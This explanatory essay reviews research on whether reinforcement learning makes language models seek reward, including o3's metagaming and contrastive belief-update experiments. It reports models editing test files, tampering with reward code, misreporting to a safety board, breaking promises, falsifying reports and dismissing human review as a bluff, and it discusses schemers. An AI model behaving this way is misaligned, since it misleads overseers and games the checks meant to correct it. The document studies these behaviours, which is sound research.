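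Two other reasons led Turner to think reward optimization more likely than in 2022. First, pretraining text contains the stereotype of a clever AI that always seeks reward, and a model that sees itself as a clever AI may act that way. Second, language models have turned out to be easy to steer. Turner suggests that developers could deliberately produce a reward optimizer by telling a model to do its tasks for the sake of a numerical reward, then training it on the resulting answers with that instruction removed. If a model acquired the motive in either way, credit assignment would not have had to produce it from scratch.

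Giving up the timing argument leaves open whether thoughts about reward, once a model has them, earn enough to grow.

### Reward optimization and specification gaming

Language models often cheat on coding tasks, and many readers took this as proof that Turner's essay was wrong. Turner replies that the usual term for such cheating, "reward hacking", has covered two different things since Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016.

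In reward optimization, a system tries to raise the numerical reward for its own sake. It might overwrite the reward function to always return the largest possible number, or search for whatever input its reward model scores highest. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well. For example, a model asked to write a function might write code that just returns the answers the tests expect. Turner holds that nearly all observed cases are specification gaming, which the essay was not about.

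Some cases are hard to classify. One commenter described a model that was told to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer instead. Another replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, so the model had tampered with what the function measures rather than the function itself. This distinction doesn't establish the model's motive. A model could fake test answers because it wants reward, or overwrite a timer because it took its instructions too literally.

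A model's written reasoning also leaves its motive unclear. Turner lists four ways to read a model's statement that some action will get it a higher reward. The model may be speaking loosely about doing well, copying how AIs talk in its pretraining text, treating reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward itself.

For evidence on tampering, Turner cites Sycophancy to Subterfuge, a 2024 Anthropic paper. Anthropic trained a model on increasingly serious kinds of gaming, starting with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. Turner says the model altered that code in 8 of 33,000 trials, while Anthropic's summary gives 45 of 32,768. Both rates are far below 1%, even though the earlier training had encouraged gaming, and this supports Turner's view. But a model without the earlier training never tampered in 100,000 trials, so gaming did spread a little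 from the easier tasks to the reward code. The experiment also provides no evidence about models that choose actions for their reward without tampering, and Turner accepts that nobody has good data on those.

Turner has written two forecasting questions that published results could settle. The answer to one is yes if a result shows a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets all of these criteria:

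- Given a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.
- It learned this from standard training, without instructions to maximize reward and without fine-tuning on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or stored values, or by deceiving the process that assigns reward.

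The other question is whether such a system could arise spontaneously. A result must meet the criteria above and pass at least one further check. Researchers could replicate it in a model trained on no text about AI, show that it persists after stereotypes about badly behaved AI are removed, or show by credible analysis that reinforcement learning alone produced it. Turner still predicts that no reward optimizer will arise spontaneously.

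These questions require the model to influence the signal, which is stricter than a test of the credit-assignment argument has to be. A model that wrote whatever it expected its grader to like, purely for the reward, would not count unless it also deceived or tampered. It would still show that training can strengthen a motive directed at reward.

### More talk of graders

OpenAI looked for signs of such a motive in o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. OpenAI's March 2026 post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, covers part of the reinforcement learning that built up o3's capabilities, before any safety training. The researchers counted how often o3 reasoned about grading or oversight that was not part of the scenario it was given. They call this metagaming, a term from board games for using knowledge from outside the game.

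Metagaming became more common during training, both in tests of alignment and in difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in a scenario that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often.

Incentives also made a difference. In one test, the developers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that a high score would block its deployment. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased over training in this version, but not in a version where a low score would block deployment.

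In many of the alignment tests, misbehavior became more common or stayed about as common as before. In one scenario, for example, the model could misreport its answers to a safety board, and it did so often throughout training, with no clear trend. Successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very rare. Thinking about the grader may have helped o3 in legitimate ways, such as guessing what hidden tests would check.

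*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* uses a prompt that asks for an even or an odd number, while a hint in a field beside it indicates that the opposite choice earns the reward. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from late in training followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the finished o3. It did so even when the hint was written in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language. Some attempts still followed the hint after the prompt said that this would be misaligned and that people would review the reasoning. In several of these, the model decided that the threat of review was a bluff.

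Prompts are a poor way to study motives because a model that recognizes a conflict between user and grader as a test may choose whichever side it thinks the testers want.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research changed a model's beliefs through training rather than through the prompt. They fine-tuned two copies of the model, each on documents from a different fictional world. In one world, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then wrote code for ordinary tasks whose prompts mentioned neither preference.

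The researchers wrote a description of each authority's preference, had a language model extract the individual facts, and had it expand those facts into about 4,600 blog posts, memos, news articles and other texts. They trained each copy on the documents for both authorities in a single pass of about 20 million tokens, using the usual next-token loss. The documents described what the authorities wanted but never showed an AI complying, because the model might have imitated the example.

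The two authorities had to disagree because, in earlier trials, a model had assumed that one authority agreed with another. The model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and switched to comprehensions. In the same way, a model that cared only about users could follow a grader's preference because it assumed that users shared it. Documents in which users want the opposite rule out this explanation.

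The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them − rate when the other authority wants them.

If one copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues also compare log-odds, the logarithm of the rate divided by one minus the rate.

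Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always identified the authority that the version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and the original model's existing lean toward the grader, but the check still partly failed.

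### Results for o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, again without safety training. They tested three matters of style, six pairs of authorities and both directions of disagreement, which required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoint against every other authority. Gaps between users, leadership and European law changed much less, so the later model had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

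The increase was clearest on short Python tasks and on a task that involved breaking a promise. The evidence was mixed on programming exercises and on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma.

The promise task also tested honesty. The model can complete its assignment only with a tool that requires administrator rights, and to get those rights it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. One set of documents taught that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set taught the reverse.

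| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late model had broken the promise about as often before reading the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they made it less honest. The large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. Both sets of documents made the early model break its promise much less than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, gave the same pattern, with a small gap early in training and a large one late.

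### Models that had learned to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, with reinforcement learning on coding tasks scored by tests, and both learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the original versions on short Python tasks in which the models chose between comprehensions and loops. Averaged over the three opposing authorities, the gap toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

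The documents never mentioned editing tests, which is unrelated to choosing between a comprehension and a loop. Training on one kind of cheating had made the models more responsive to the grader's wishes in general. The larger increase in gpt-oss-120b fits Redwood's earlier impression that the training affected that model more strongly.

The credit-assignment argument should lead one to expect these results when a model already has the concept of a grader and gains from using it. The results are also evidence against using the argument to conclude that reinforcement learning cannot make a model's behavior depend on what it thinks earns reward.

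The evidence has several weaknesses. The trend over time comes from one training run of one model, and most of the tasks were short. The documents about the grader may have been more convincing than those about users, which could inflate any one gap but would not easily explain why the gap grew. Fine-tuning on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs, and the models did not always recall those beliefs during a task. Each setting relied on one fine-tuned copy. Across five repeats of one setting on a smaller model, the rates varied by only 4 to 6 points, but the repeats shared most of their documents.

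### Approval as an end or as a means

Højmark and colleagues say their measure cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval as a means to another goal. For example, a model might please its grader so that training does not change it, and plan to pursue a different goal later. Both models would change their behavior in the same way if they learned that the grader prefers double quotes.

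The measure doesn't show that the model wants the reward number either. In the promise task, finishing the assignment and satisfying the grader require the same behavior, so the late checkpoint might want to finish tasks and treat the grader as the judge of what counts as finished. One commenter on Turner's views described o3 similarly, as a model that wants to "solve the task" in a sense closer to reward than to what people intended. The coding-style results are harder to explain this way, because a function works equally well with single or double quotes.

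Redwood Research proposes an "honest test" to tell these motives apart. Developers would give a model real control over its reward in an isolated environment and tell it the truth about the situation. A model that wants reward on the current task should set the reward to its maximum, even if it expects the developers to retrain it afterwards, while a model that wants to stay in use or has plans for later should leave the reward unchanged.

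The test works only if the model believes the offer, so the o3 checkpoint that dismissed human review as a bluff would be hard to test this way. In the discussion of the toy environment, some readers thought o3 wanted only reward on the current task. Someone who had worked with the model replied that "we can't tell what it is".

### The behavioral selection model

Several motives can earn the same reward, so a theory of training has to explain which of them training strengthens. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines cognitive patterns as computations in a network that affect its actions. A pattern has more influence the more the network's actions depend on it. During training, a pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead to that gain.

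The essay represents this as a causal graph. For a coding model, actions affect how many tests pass and what score a reward model gives. These add up to the reward, which determines which patterns still have influence when people use the model. To predict how much influence a motive will have, one finds its target on the graph and checks whether pursuing that target would also increase the motive's influence.

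Suppose a model wants a large number in the log file that records its rewards. Whether training strengthens this motive depends on whether the model can edit the log. If it can do so without affecting the reward used in training, its success doesn't strengthen the motive. If it can't edit the log, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the logged number and the training reward, so training strengthens the motive.

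Three families of motives do as well as possible on such a graph. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something else closely tied to being selected. Schemers want a later result, such as long-term power, and seek influence as a means to it. The third family combines narrower motives, such as passing tests and scoring well with the reward model, that together lead to the same actions. A motive to do what the developers intended does slightly worse whenever the reward is flawed.

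Even fitness-seekers could want different things. Redwood Research distinguishes wanting reward for a whole episode from wanting the return on a single action. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow the action, with later ones usually counting for less. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and counts in full, the two amounts are equal and training cannot favor either motive. A desire for low loss has the same kind of ambiguity.

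When several motives earn equal reward, pretraining can determine which one a model ends up with by making it more likely at the start. The essay suggests that many current models don't learn some kinds of cheating that would have earned reward because they never tried them during reinforcement learning. If so, pretraining still protects a model from some motives, but only those it rarely or never acts on.

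### How fast rare reasoning grows

A short calculation shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose a model reasons about its reward in a fraction p of its attempts, and those attempts earn g more on average than the others. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows that the average push on an option is the chance of sampling it times its advantage over the average reward. If attempts without the reasoning earn r, the average reward is r + pg. Attempts with the reasoning earn r + g, so their advantage over the average is (1 − p)g, and the push is

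p(1 − p)g.

With g = 0.3, the push is 0.0003 at p = 0.001 and 0.027 at p = 0.1, which is 90 times larger even though the reasoning is equally useful in both cases. The last column below assumes that each step adds the push to the log-odds of the reasoning.

| Starting p | Push when g = 0.3 | Steps until p reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never |
| 0.001 | 0.0003 | About 3,400 |
| 0.1 | 0.027 | About 45 |

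In the old timing argument, p is 0 early in training. Pretraining makes p positive, and the formula then predicts growth, though possibly very slow, as long as g stays positive.

But g, the advantage of thinking about reward, can shrink during training. It disappears if the model learns to do the task just as well without thinking about reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* gives an example in which honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and cheating always succeeds. A model that starts out rarely cheating first learns to work honestly, but cheating keeps an advantage of 0.2 and takes over if training continues long enough. If the model could learn to solve every task honestly, cheating would lose this advantage.

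Real training also estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small language models that played text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but after it has failed twice, a hammer is the better choice. The researchers wrote all the pretraining games, so they could control how often those games showed a player switching tools in time.

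When the switch to the hammer appeared in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures in the games, models learned it in 21 of 30 reinforcement learning runs. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, models learned it in none of 90 runs. In those 90 runs, the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half, because training kept rewarding the key, which usually works. The simple formula does not capture this effect because it treats each choice separately.

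The method compares groups of attempts at the same puzzle, and the model can learn the switch from a group only if at least one attempt switches and wins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the expected number of such groups predicts whether a run will succeed. About 10 groups gave a one-in-ten chance of success, 35 an even chance, and 80 a nine-in-ten chance. The model could therefore learn a switch at the 1-in-232 level with more training, and it did so in 15 of 20 runs with four or eight times the original training budget.

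In most runs, the model learned to switch tools for all nine tested rules or for none. In one run, it never tried the hammer on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned the general skill of trying the other tool after a failure. Reasoning about graders could spread similarly, from tasks where it earned reward to tasks where the model had never used it. But the puzzle models learned an action, and the experiment did not involve motives.

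### Training on many environments

*Physics of RL* extends the calculation to many environments, each with its own kind of task and its own reward. In its equations, strengthening reward-directed reasoning in one environment also strengthens it somewhat in the others, so adding environments can make up for such reasoning being rarer at the start. Suppose there are 1,000 similar environments and a tenth of each update carries over to each of the others. The total push in each environment is then about 101 times (1 + 999 × 0.1) what it would be if that environment were the only one. At p = 0.001 and g = 0.3, this raises the push from 0.0003 to about 0.03, slightly more than a single environment gives at p = 0.1.

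In simulations where reasoning about reward had an advantage from the start, the number of environments needed for it to win out followed a power law in how rare it was at first. That advantage can disappear if skill at doing the tasks without thinking about reward carries over between environments just as well, because that skill can then catch up in all of them. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic is also useful in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

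*Physics of RL* warns against taking its details seriously. Its equations sort attempts into two kinds and assume that practice with one kind of reasoning does not improve the other. The post proposes building small language models in which researchers could measure the starting rate, the advantage and how much practice with one kind carries over to the other. Nobody has published these numbers for o3's training, so the growth that Højmark and colleagues found is consistent with the equations but does not test them.

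Some evidence suggests that the advantage is positive in practice. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which has an internal representation of its grader. When Anthropic steered the model's activations against that representation, the model's behavior changed and it earned less reward in training.

### What carries over to prediction loss

As with reward, a model can learn what a training loss is from ordinary text, and it can do so during pretraining, while gradient steps are still changing its weights. The timing argument therefore gives no more reason to rule out a desire for low loss than a desire for reward, except early in pretraining. In the grader experiments, Højmark and colleagues used only next-token training to teach the models what the grader would reward. How far the models acted on that knowledge depended on their earlier reinforcement learning.

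The advantage g is much harder to find in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a grader can reward behavior that conflicts with the intended task, such as breaking a promise, but pretraining on text has no clear counterpart to such a grader. If honest prediction already gives the lowest expected loss, then g = 0 and the push is 0 at every value of p, however varied the text is.

The fraction p also does not apply straightforwardly to pretraining, which does not sample lines of reasoning for a reward to strengthen. Reward-seeking in o3 is therefore good evidence that gradient updates can strengthen a motive directed at a training signal when the motive improves performance on that signal, but much weaker evidence that such a motive improves performance in prediction training.

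Researchers could adapt the method of opposing beliefs to test a base model. They would train one copy on documents saying that programmers write single quotes but that the training program scores every quotation mark in code as if it were double, and train another copy on documents saying the reverse. Both copies would then continue ordinary Python files. A network that models the text should follow what it learned about programmers, while a loss-motivated network should follow what it learned about the scoring.
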